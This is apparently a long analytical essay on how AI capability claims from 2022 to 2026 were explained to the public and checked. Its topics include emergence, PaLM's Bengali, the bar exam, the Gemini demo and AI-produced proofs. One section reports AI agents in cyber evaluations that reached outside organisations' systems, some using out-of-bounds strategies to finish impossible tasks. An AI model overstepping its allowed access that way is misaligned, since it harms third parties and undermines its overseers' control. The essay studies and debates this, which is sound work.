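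Berti and colleagues adopt the same standard and report that few of the 137 abilities on Wei's list have met it, mostly because no one has looked. The most developed case in their survey is recognising abstract patterns, such as the form that "dog, cat, dog" shares with "red, blue, red". Yang and colleagues (2025) traced this skill through three stages. Early parts of the network replace the words with something like variables, middle parts continue the pattern, and late parts turn the result back into words. They found these stages in three families of models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The four versions of GPT-2 largely lacked the first stage and did badly on the task.

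More recent experiments have tracked skills as they appear during the training of a single model. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a small model's output, including word length and vocabulary, shifted at the same moment, which a scoring threshold would not explain. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examines tasks such as copying a string of characters, which a model can do only if it has learned which earlier tokens to draw on. The skill appeared abruptly, at the same time as the model learned such a pattern, and the timing varied with the random starting values. The researchers also intervened by transplanting the learned patterns into an earlier version of the model, and the skill appeared there too.

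That experiment supports both sudden change and the role of luck, since larger models acquired the skills earlier and in more of the runs. But the sudden change occurred during training, whereas the 2022 claim was about sudden change from one model size to the next. Each model could acquire a skill suddenly even if the point in training at which this happens shifts smoothly as models grow. The tasks are also far simpler than answering examination questions.

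Whether these abilities appear suddenly is still disputed, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) notes. *From Approximation to Emergence* advises readers to give more weight to a claimed jump if it still appears with a different measure, question set and prompt, and if someone has found the mechanism behind it. Few of the examples from 2022 have been checked in all these ways.

Schaeffer and colleagues disputed that the abilities appeared suddenly, not that they existed. They changed how answers were scored but not the answers themselves, so a sum that was right under one measure was right under the other. If their explanation holds for GPT-3's addition, the largest model can still add, and the smaller models were closer to adding correctly than their scores suggested.

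## Emergence as an explanation given to the public, 2023 to 2026

While researchers argued over whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow, a looser idea of emergence reached a television audience. On 16 April 2023 the American network CBS broadcast a *60 Minutes* news programme about Google. The narrator called "emergent properties" the most mysterious AI issue the programme covered, and said that some systems "are teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have", according to Rev's *Google's Developers on the Future of AI on 60 Minutes Transcript*. The example was a Google program that adapted "on its own" after somebody prompted it in the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know".

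James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, then told viewers that the program could "translate all of Bengali" after very little prompting, and that Google was now working towards a thousand languages. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said that people in the field call such systems a "black box" because they cannot fully tell why one gives a particular answer. When the correspondent, Scott Pelley, objected that Google had released something it did not fully understand, Pichai replied that nobody fully understands the human mind either.

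### The Bengali in the training data

The program was PaLM, the model behind Google's chatbot Bard. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, looked up PaLM's training data in Google's own paper. She was then working at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Mitchell (2023) wrote on Twitter that the CBS claim "appears to be a lie". BuzzFeed News reported that Bengali made up 0.026 per cent of the training text. Mitchell explained that a prompt in Bengali draws out what the model has already learned of the language.

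PaLM's training text included a large amount of Bengali, even though Bengali made up only 0.026 per cent of it. The full text came to about 780 billion tokens, so that share is about 203 million. The Daily Beast gives a figure of roughly 194 million Bengali tokens from the same paper. Fox News put the share at 0.006 per cent, but that would be only 47 million tokens, which does not fit that count. Even if each Bengali word took up four tokens, 194 million tokens would be almost 50 million words, or nearly 500 novels of 100,000 words each.

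So CBS's narrator was wrong to say that Google had not trained PaLM on Bengali. Neither Manyika nor Pichai said this on air, and a Google spokesman, Jason Post, told BuzzFeed News that the company had never claimed it. CBS may have cut fuller answers from the interviews, but nobody from Google mentioned the Bengali training text in the broadcast.

Post defended a narrower claim, that Google had trained PaLM to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but not to translate or answer questions. Pichai had said much the same when he demonstrated PaLM in 2022, adding that it had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English", meaning sentences paired with their translations. That addition is doubtful, because training text taken from the web contains translations that nobody deliberately included. In May 2023, Briakou and colleagues at Google reported finding more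 than 30 million translated pairs, in at least 44 languages, in PaLM's training text.

It remains true that Google did not set out to teach PaLM to translate Bengali and that PaLM could do it anyway, but how well is less clear. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asked what "all of Bengali" meant and how Google had tested it, and called the statement "unscoped" and "unsubstantiated".

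Other outlets repeated the stronger version. Quartz reported that the system "taught itself Bengali". When the clip went viral again, NDTV attributed the whole account to Pichai, although in the broadcast he had talked only about the black box.

### Three meanings of "emergent"

Part of the trouble is that people used "emergent" in three senses in the 60 Minutes broadcast and the argument that followed: for skills that nobody programmed by hand, skills that appear suddenly in larger models, and skills that nobody can explain. Calling a skill emergent requires different evidence in each sense.

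Skills that nobody programmed by hand are common. The same broadcast showed small robots playing football at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Engineers had used recordings of human movement to teach the robots to move, and had then given them only the goal of scoring. The program tried moves for about two weeks and kept those that worked. Raia Hadsell, who ran the research, described the players' coordination as "emerging in the play". She was right that no engineer had written a rule for when to pass. But nobody writes such rules for any neural network, even a simple spam filter, so emergence in this sense is not surprising.

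Under the 2022 definition, an ability is emergent if it appears suddenly as models get larger. To show that Bengali translation met this definition, Google would have had to report that smaller versions of PaLM failed at it and the largest succeeded, and then answer the objection that the scoring rule had produced the jump. CBS gave no scores for any version, and neither did Post, who still said that PaLM had "learned these emergent capabilities on its own".

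The idea that nobody can explain the skill is half true. No one could trace how PaLM produced a particular Bengali sentence. But people can know where a skill came from without knowing how the network carries it out, and anyone who had read Google's paper knew that PaLM had seen a great deal of Bengali. How surprising a result seems depends on what the audience knows about the training. *Google CEO peddles #AIhype on CBS 60 minutes* (Bjarnason, 2023) excerpts a post in which Bender made this point, saying that surprise is to be expected "if you create ignorance about the training data".

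Manyika gave a plain explanation earlier in the programme, when Pelley was shaken by a story Bard wrote about a man whose wife could not conceive and a stranger grieving after a miscarriage. Manyika said the model was only predicting the next word and had learned from books full of human feeling, so it was "no surprise" that the output sometimes looked as if there were somebody behind it. The same kind of explanation would have been enough for Bengali.

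Pichai used the term more ambitiously. He described one view that these programs only repeat material from the internet and another that they show "emergent properties", such as the ability to create, reason and plan. He recommended humility about which is right. Bender told her followers that "emergent properties" had become "the respectable way of saying AGI" (human-level artificial general intelligence). Her complaint is fair about the broadcast but unfair to researchers who use the 2022 definition, because a test can show that an ability does not meet it.

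In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) give a general account of how such words work. Polysemy means that one word has several related meanings, and they call it strategic when speakers benefit from leaving more than one meaning open. They coin "glosslighting" for using a technical term in a way that suggests its everyday meaning, while being able to fall back on the technical definition if somebody objects.

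One of their examples is "reasoning". Jason Wei, lead author of the 2022 paper on emergent abilities, also led a paper showing that language models answer some questions better if they first write out intermediate steps. Wei and colleagues left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'", but their title says that the method "elicits reasoning". Specialists read this as a statement about benchmark scores, while most other people would take it to mean that the machine thinks.

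LaCroix and colleagues require only that the confusion be foreseeable and that institutions reward it, not that anyone intend it. Critics therefore don't have to prove bad faith, but the charge is also easy to bring, since scientists in every field borrow everyday words. A sensible check is to compare what an audience came to believe with what the speaker defends when challenged. The Bengali case meets that standard fairly well. Viewers heard about a language the system had not been trained to know, and Google later defended a claim about tasks the system had not been trained to do. The fit is imperfect because CBS made the first statement and Google the second. But LaCroix and colleagues also expect journalists to pick up suggestive terms from companies and amplify them, which benefits the companies without their having said anything false.

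### Agents outside their test environments

In July 2026 AI companies had something more serious to explain, because their agents had entered other organisations' computer systems. An agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop, letting it use tools such as a web browser or code editor until it finishes a task.

On 21 July, OpenAI said its models had caused a security incident that Hugging Face had reported the week before (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026). OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of two models, one of them unreleased, and called the result an "unprecedented cyber incident". Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part but found it "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously" (Alspach, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*, 2026).

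OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, its main rival, to search its own records. On 30 July Anthropic announced that three of its models had reached the systems of three outside organisations during similar tests. Two of the organisations had not noticed. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026), Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm or stolen information. Meta disclosed its own incident in early August.

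The companies gave different explanations. Anthropic's was mostly about the test conditions. Its staff had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. However, a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests had left internet access open, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic said it took full responsibility and suspended all such tests that could reach the public internet.

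OpenAI at first treated the intrusion mainly as a security problem, but its explanation changed over the summer. On 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the things needed to understand the intrusion. A passage quoted by Reece (2026) adds that the agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible, and that some turned to "increasingly risky and out-of-bounds strategies" as they put in more effort. By September, OpenAI had settled on the view that its models had been "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", as it wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*.

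LaCroix and colleagues also examine the word "misaligned". Programmers used to call unintended behaviour a bug, which sounds like a defect in a product. "Misalignment" sounds more like a clash of values between two parties, even when the problem is a manufacturing fault. There is still a practical reason for a new word, because a programmer can find a bug in a line of code and correct it, but no such line exists for a tendency that a network picked up in training.

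### The argument over "rogue models"

The press went further than the companies' own reports. The New York Times and the Washington Post both wrote that OpenAI's models "went rogue", and Wired wrote that they "escaped containment". Cybernetic Forests' *The System From Nowhere* collects these headlines and criticizes OpenAI's developers, who in its account "trained a model to find exploits and then acted surprised that it found them". It also lists what the headlines leave out: OpenAI had removed the models' usual blocks on hacking and had run the test on a machine with a live network connection.

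Bender and Timnit Gebru published the best-known version of this criticism in MIT Technology Review on 22 September. Gebru had co-led Google's AI ethics team with Mitchell and now runs an independent research institute. In *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, Gebru and Bender (2026) argue that the hacking incidents resulted from poor security, and that the companies' mathematical results that summer were less new than they looked. Their main objection is to the language. They write that calling software "superintelligence" or a "rogue model" presents the product, rather than the company that built it, as the one acting. The company can then advertise the product as superhuman while avoiding responsibility for its own actions.

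Gebru was blunter in an October interview with The Paper (2026), a Chinese news site. She said OpenAI's researchers trained models to exploit weaknesses and then tested them, and the models did what they had been trained to do. With proper isolation, she said, the models could not have reached the internet. She worries that if a chatbot tells a child something dangerous, its maker might use the same kind of excuse and say that the chatbot said it, not the company.

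Some critics suspected that the companies welcomed the publicity. A commentary in Common Dreams notes that the disclosures came while the firms were courting stock-market investors, and concludes that "a rogue agent doubles as a press release". The suspicion is reasonable but does not fully explain the disclosures. Nobody was pressing Anthropic to reveal the intrusions, and two of the three victims had not noticed them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with no product to sell, also reported unsanctioned behaviour by an Anthropic model in its own tests.

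Gebru and Bender are right about the headlines, and right that people made the decisions that mattered. But poor isolation explains only how the agents got out, not why they tried to do things nobody had asked them to do. Developers choose the training text, the tasks and what counts as success, but they do not write the behaviour that results. Nobody at OpenAI specified that an agent with an impossible task should look for answers on another company's servers. A better barrier would have protected Hugging Face, but the tendency would have remained and appeared later in some setting without a barrier.

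This applies much more to OpenAI's case than to Anthropic's. Anthropic's models acted on false information about where they were, so a large part of the fault lay in the set-up. OpenAI says its agents crossed limits to finish the job. Gebru and OpenAI both trace the behaviour to training, so they agree on more than their language suggests. They disagree about whether it is a reason for alarm about the models or only about the people running them.

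Calling behaviour unintended also doesn't have to excuse anyone. A dog's owner can be liable for a bite that nobody wanted. A company that admits it cannot predict what its product will do has given a reason for stricter precautions, and for asking why it ran the test without them. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* in the left-wing American magazine The Nation, took the summer's reports at face value and concluded that governments should regulate aggressively. So people can believe that the models are dangerous and still hold the companies responsible, though Gebru and Bender may well be right that many readers of a "rogue AI" headline don't reason that way.

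### Explanations that could turn out wrong

"It emerged" and "it went rogue" are both weak explanations because they would fit almost any surprising behaviour, so neither can be shown to be wrong. A better explanation includes what was in the training, the conditions of the test, and a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

Briakou and colleagues came close to this for PaLM. To test whether accidental translations in the training text were the source of its skill, they trained small models with and without them. The models trained without them translated markedly worse, but the difference shrank as the models grew. This supports the critics, who said the skill came from the data, but it also leaves some room for Google's claim, because larger models seemed to depend less on ready-made examples. Mitchell's statement that no AI can speak a language it has never had access to could also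 be tested, but someone would have to remove a language completely from the training text and see what the model did.

Outsiders can check some reports on the 2026 incidents more fully than others. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the instructions, the faulty connection and the missing safeguards. It discloses that the company's first search, of about 141,000 test records, missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's staff found it only while gathering records to share with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems. They then searched roughly 481 million records, using Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged by an initial scan, and found no other case as serious.

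People who fear AI more than Gebru does have criticized OpenAI's technical report. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the report quotes almost none of the models' written reasoning, while METR's separate report does quote it, and that OpenAI treats a deep problem as routine. Gebru does not accept METR as a real auditor either, because its funders and social circle overlap with those of the AI companies. She wants experienced security specialists to examine the companies' practices.

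The rival accounts of the Hugging Face incident lead to different predictions. If poor isolation fully explains the incident, the same agents should follow the task's rules in a properly sealed test. If the cause is training that rewards success on tasks with no acceptable way to give up, the agents should break the rules even in a sealed test, but less often when they are allowed to report that a task is impossible. Testing this requires access to the unreleased model that OpenAI says was mainly responsible.

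## Capability claims that were checked, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, outsiders have checked many of the best-known claims about what AI can do, either by giving a system the same task or by inspecting what it produced. Some checks supported only a weaker version of the claim, while others showed that the doubters were wrong.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its most widely reported result was a score of 298 out of 400 on a simulated version of the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) placed this score at about the 90th percentile of test-takers, compared with about the 10th for the previous model, GPT-3.5.

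The percentile depends on who else took the exam, and the examiners publish no official percentiles. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for the source of OpenAI's figure and found none in its report. The researchers who ran the simulated exam had said in a footnote that a chart from a recent sitting would put GPT-4 near the 90th percentile. A chart for the Illinois exam of February 2019 gives about that result. But most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than the July group. Martínez therefore compared the same score with other groups:

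| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates. Martínez assumed that first-timers' scores follow a bell curve, took the mean from the examiners' published average, and estimated the spread from New York's pass rate. On that curve, 31 per cent of first-timers score below 270, the most common pass mark, and 62 per cent score below GPT-4. So of every 100 first-timers, 69 pass, and GPT-4 outscores 31 of those 69, or 45 per cent.

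Martínez also repeated the multiple-choice half of the exam. Over 50 runs GPT-4 got 75.6 per cent of the questions right, compared with 75.7 originally. Its score varied with the prompt. It scored 70.9 per cent with a bare request to answer the question and 79.5 with worked examples, which moved it from the 64th percentile of first-timers to the 87th. The essay marks are less certain. The original graders had no official marking guide and no training as bar examiners, and they compared GPT-4's essays with sample answers whose own marks were unknown.

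VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who ran the original test rejected Martínez's conclusion. No single comparison group is correct, but someone deciding whether to consult GPT-4 instead of a lawyer would want the last row of the table. OpenAI's figure came closest to the first row. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 by any of these comparisons. Martínez put GPT-3.5 at about the 2nd percentile of first-time test takers, and GPT-4 scored 28 points above the usual pass mark.

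### Google's Gemini video

In December 2023 Google published a video in which its new model, Gemini, seemed to watch a person's hands and chat about what they were doing. The description under the video said that Google had shortened the pauses, but according to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*, Google confirmed that Gemini had not been responding to speech or moving pictures. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that staff had made the video by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text", a statement that Android Authority also quotes.

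In one scene of the video, a hand forms a rock, then paper, then scissors, and Gemini names the game. Google's developer blog showed that staff had given Gemini the three pictures together, with a written hint that it was a game. Someone had already picked the important moments out of the footage, so the scene was not evidence that Gemini could do this itself. Robison (2023), in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*, reports that Hsiao, a Google vice-president, called the video "completely real" and said that Google had only shortened parts of it. Gemini had written the answers, but viewers had no way of knowing what prompts it had been given.

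The correction took days, largely because Google had described on its own blog how the video was made. The video had presented a product as finished when it was more than a year away. By 2025 the Gemini app could hold a spoken conversation about what a phone's camera was showing.

### Doctors and programmers

In June 2025 Microsoft announced that its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, had solved about 85 per cent of a set of difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Twenty-one experienced doctors averaged about 20 per cent. Each case began with a short description of a patient, and the doctor or the system had to ask for everything else, including test results. The doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Critics objected that no doctor practises this way, and that the journal chooses its cases because they are unusual.

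Microsoft's next study, published in Science in October 2026, addressed part of this criticism. The doctors, all generalists, could now use reference materials. On the hardest cases they scored 36 per cent and the system 83, a gap of 47 percentage points, down from about 65 in the first study. Reference materials may not account for all of the change, since different doctors took part. The study also included more typical emergency cases, on which the doctors scored 47 per cent and the system 80. The critics were right that the first comparison had overstated the system's advantage, but the system still did much better than the doctors in a fairer one. Both studies used simulated cases, so neither shows whether patients would do better.

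Sceptics liked the result of the other test that changed after criticism, a trial reported in July 2025 by METR, the evaluation group. Sixteen experienced programmers who maintained large open-source projects listed 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to cut their working time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer when they could use it.

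METR had said that this trial covered one kind of work, with the tools of early 2025, but people often cited it as proof that AI slows programmers down. In February 2026 METR published results from a follow-up with newer tools. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4 per cent less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. METR also found that the trial had become hard to run, because some programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back the tasks they most wanted to use it for. Both choices would make AI look less useful than it is. METR concluded that the new figures were unreliable and began redesigning the experiment.

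The finding from the first trial that has held up best is the gap between the programmers' beliefs about their speed and the recorded times. That gap is a good reason to distrust surveys in which people estimate how much time AI saves them, but it offers little evidence about programmers using the tools of late 2026.

### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps an online list of the hundreds of unsolved problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5 had identified ten problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then posted that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* gives the order of these posts.

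Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", Fortune (2025) reported. On Bloom's site, "open" means only that he does not know of a published solution. GPT-5 had found papers he did not know about that already contained the answers. Weil deleted the post.

Some of the criticism also went too far. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own". But Bloom said that GPT-5 had found references, and Sellke's earlier wording is consistent with that. Finding a forgotten paper that solves a problem under another name is useful, and the specialist who kept the list had missed all ten. Weil's post wrongly presented a good search result as a discovery.

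The same confusion has recurred since. The mathematician Terence Tao had tracked 32 AI solutions to Erdős problems, and 14 of them turned out to be in earlier papers, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). Nobody had found an earlier source for the other 18.

### Claude Mythos and the software flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said it would not release to the public. It gave access to about a dozen large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to about 40 others that maintain important software. According to Anthropic, Mythos had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The restriction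 was meant to give defenders time to repair such flaws before attackers had equally capable tools.

Some people called this marketing, as they had when OpenAI held back GPT-2, because describing a model as too dangerous to sell promotes the company that built it. Outsiders could not test Mythos, and they could inspect few of the flaws, because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. There was a good reason for the secrecy, but it meant that the public had to take most of the claim on trust.

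A more technical objection came from tests by AISLE, a security company. It gave small, freely available models the code that contained some of the flaws Anthropic had described, and they spotted many of them. This is only limited evidence that Mythos was less exceptional than it sounded, because AISLE had already picked out the relevant code. Mythos had searched whole projects containing millions of lines, and choosing where to look is a large part of finding flaws.

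Later evidence supports the claim that the flaws were real. Mozilla reported later in April that a single new version of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found. Mozilla's engineers had to understand each flaw to fix it, so this is much better evidence than a count from the company selling the model. In October the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, rushed out fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had found these with models from OpenAI and Google, so by then Anthropic's models were not the only ones that could find such flaws.

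The evidence on danger is more mixed. By late October attackers had exploited the PHP flaws on a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks. In November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents. It also said the methods were not new and good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen. Attackers were using cheap open models or illicitly resold access, and restricting one company's best model does not prevent that. Nobody can say how many attacks would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos in April. The checks largely supported the capability claim, though Anthropic may still have welcomed the publicity.

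### FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3

The research group Epoch AI built the FrontierMath benchmark so that AI companies could not easily exhaust it. Mathematicians wrote new problems for it and kept nearly all of them private. In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 problems that took professors and postdoctoral researchers weeks to devise. The best model scored about 5 per cent. Together, the models had solved three problems, all by relying on assumptions they had not justified. Epoch said on its website that some of the problems might resist AI for decades.

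Fourteen months later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent. In *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, written for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, henry (2026) reported that it also solved the one problem no model had solved before. Jay Pantone, who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was quite close to his own. His remark is useful because FrontierMath marks only the final answer, so a model can score a point without a proof.

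The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier 4 it repaired 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. These corrections cannot explain the rise. Even if all 19 faulty problems had been impossible to get right in 2025, the three solved problems would be three out of 31, or just under 10 per cent.

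OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems, which is a fair reason for suspicion. But Anthropic, which had no such access, had already scored 90.2 per cent on the corrected Tier 4 with Claude Fable 5. Privileged access might have helped OpenAI with the last few points, but it could not have produced most of the increase.

Another of Astra's scores depended heavily on the test conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave only one figure in its headline, 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, gave 62.7 per cent. Both figures are correct. Astra scored 62.7 with the foundation's standard software, which passes each puzzle to the model and lets it keep notes as it goes. It scored 99.9 with different connecting software,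 a "provider adapter", as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) explains. The higher figure shows what Astra can do with favourable software, and the lower one is better for comparing it with other models on equal terms.

### Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery

In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 copies of Claude, working together for 21 hours, had searched DNA databases and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that biologists have adapted to edit genes. In early October nobody yet knew what the new system does.

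Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had done doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude while using it for research. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the announcement implied. Anthropic told the New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

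Two groups can find the same thing independently, particularly when both search the same public databases. If Anthropic's denial is accurate, it rules out the most direct ways for the Copenhagen result to have reached Claude, but it leaves open how much humans guided the work. A full record of the instructions that Anthropic's staff gave the agents would do much to settle that question, and dated files from Copenhagen would show how closely the findings match. Neither side disputes that the enzyme system exists, but they disagree about who deserves credit and how much Claude did by itself.

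### The proofs of autumn 2026

The first dispute over the year's mathematics was also about credit. On 8 September OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for flowing liquids and gases always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers million-dollar prizes. Within days OpenAI corrected its announcement to acknowledge the contribution of Spanish mathematicians, one of whom said "the method is ours", according to RTVE's *El "juego de ecuaciones" que acercó a matemáticos españoles* (2026). There was therefore some basis for Gebru and Bender's complaint that the summer's results were less new than they looked, but a previously open problem now had a solution.

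Leading mathematicians acknowledged the ability. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a declaration published on Tao's blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They wrote that language models could now "solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics", but objected that companies were using those problems as a benchmark, which harmed mathematics and the people who do it. The signatories were not promoting the companies, so their admission is strong evidence.

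On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of them and special cases of another 27 per cent. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the full solutions amount to roughly 6 per cent of those it tried. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at this level.

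In its *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, complaining that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied that the association did not speak for the whole profession. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he also wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, though he expected some to follow once people understood the ideas.

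About 42 per cent of the results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs so exactly that a small program, called a kernel, can confirm that every step follows from the rules of logic and earlier steps. Readers who distrust the author can run the kernel themselves. But the kernel checks the theorem as written in Lean, so a proof can pass even if that theorem differs from the one in the paper. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files in OpenAI's release did not state the theorem claimed in the paper.

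*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with unreleased Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. This conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The Lean version of the proof runs to 17.4 million lines, and six checking programs accept it. Nobody has read all of it, and nobody can yet explain why it works. People can still confirm that it proves the right theorem, because the statement of the hypothesis is short enough to read. Novaknown points out that the proof became public the day after Anthropic first sold shares on the stock market. That timing is a reason to read the company's press release with care, but it doesn't affect whether the checking programs accept the proof.

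People could follow the next result. A table of numbers can describe a linear transformation of ordinary space, such as a stretch or a shear. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that if the space has finitely many dimensions and the numbers are complex, every such transformation keeps at least one line in place. Mathematicians call that line an invariant subspace and use such subspaces to break a complicated transformation into simpler parts.

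In infinitely many dimensions there may be no such line. For example, moving every entry of an endless list one place to the right and putting a zero in front, so that (x₁, x₂, …) becomes (0, x₁, x₂, …), keeps no line in place. But any list that starts with zero still starts with zero afterwards, so those lists form an invariant subspace. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded transformation of a Hilbert space, the most natural infinite version of ordinary space, has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. A closed subspace contains the limits of its own sequences.

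On 2 December Anthropic published a proof by Claude that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. The proof constructs a transformation of Hilbert space that has no closed invariant subspace except the zero subspace and the whole space. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the 3,753-line Lean version and ran it through three separate kernels, all of which accepted it. The auditors also confirmed that the Lean statement uses Hilbert space. Mathematicians had found examples in a more general kind of space in the 1980s, so a proof for that kind of space would not have been new. When the auditors deleted the word "closed" from the Lean statement, which makes the theorem false, the proof no longer passed.

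Tao read the proof line by line in a video lasting more than an hour and accepted it, though he is wary of relying on the computer check, according to Lausson (2026), in *Le « Mozart des maths » a tenté une expérience*. Another mathematician, Cătălin Badea, has written an explanation of the construction for human readers. Two papers from 2023 must be wrong, because they argued that every such transformation does have an invariant subspace.

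### Why some claims lasted

When a claim turned out to be overstated, the system's output was usually genuine but had been described wrongly. GPT-4's multiple-choice answers were as good as OpenAI said, but its 90th-percentile ranking came from a weak comparison group. Gemini wrote the replies in its demo video, but it was answering different questions from the ones viewers heard. GPT-5 did find ten solutions, but they were all other people's work. It therefore helps to ask what a result is being compared with and what input the system received before asking whether the company is lying.

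The claims that held up best came with evidence that a sceptic could check without the company's help, such as a proof or a repaired flaw in Firefox. A company's reputation was a poor guide to whether its claims were true, since OpenAI made both the false Erdős claim and the sound one about FrontierMath less than a year apart. People who concluded from Weil's mistake that language models could not do original mathematics were proved wrong within months.

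These cases don't show how often AI companies' claims are false. They are famous, often because somebody found a mistake or the result was astonishing, while thousands of ordinary product claims have never been checked. To estimate an error rate, a researcher would have to list claims before knowing how they turned out, and then test every one.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a similar gap in announcements of success, calling them "a numerator without a denominator" because companies seldom disclose how many problems their systems failed to solve. Bloom, who had corrected Weil, helped build a test that counts both successes and failures. He chose 68 open Erdős problems for their interest and difficulty, and each model could spend up to $300 on each problem without human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

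Astra did far better on another controlled test in October. First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems ten research problems that already had human solutions of at most 12 pages, and thirty experts marked the answers without knowing which system had written them. On its own, Astra solved seven, and a system that academics had built around it solved nine. The same model succeeded on 3 per cent of one set of research problems and 70 per cent of another, so readers can conclude little from even an honest success rate unless they know who chose the problems and how.

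## Insiders who left and warned, 2020 to mid-2026

People who work at an AI company see things that no outside test can reveal, such as a safety review that managers skipped or a clause in a contract. Since 2020 a number of them have left and told the public what they saw, and many have also predicted what the technology will do next. These accounts and predictions need different evidence, though news reports tend to present them as a single warning. Documents or colleagues can confirm or contradict a former insider's account of what a company did. A claim that future systems will escape human control is a forecast, which may be better informed if the person worked at the company but can't be confirmed from the company's files.

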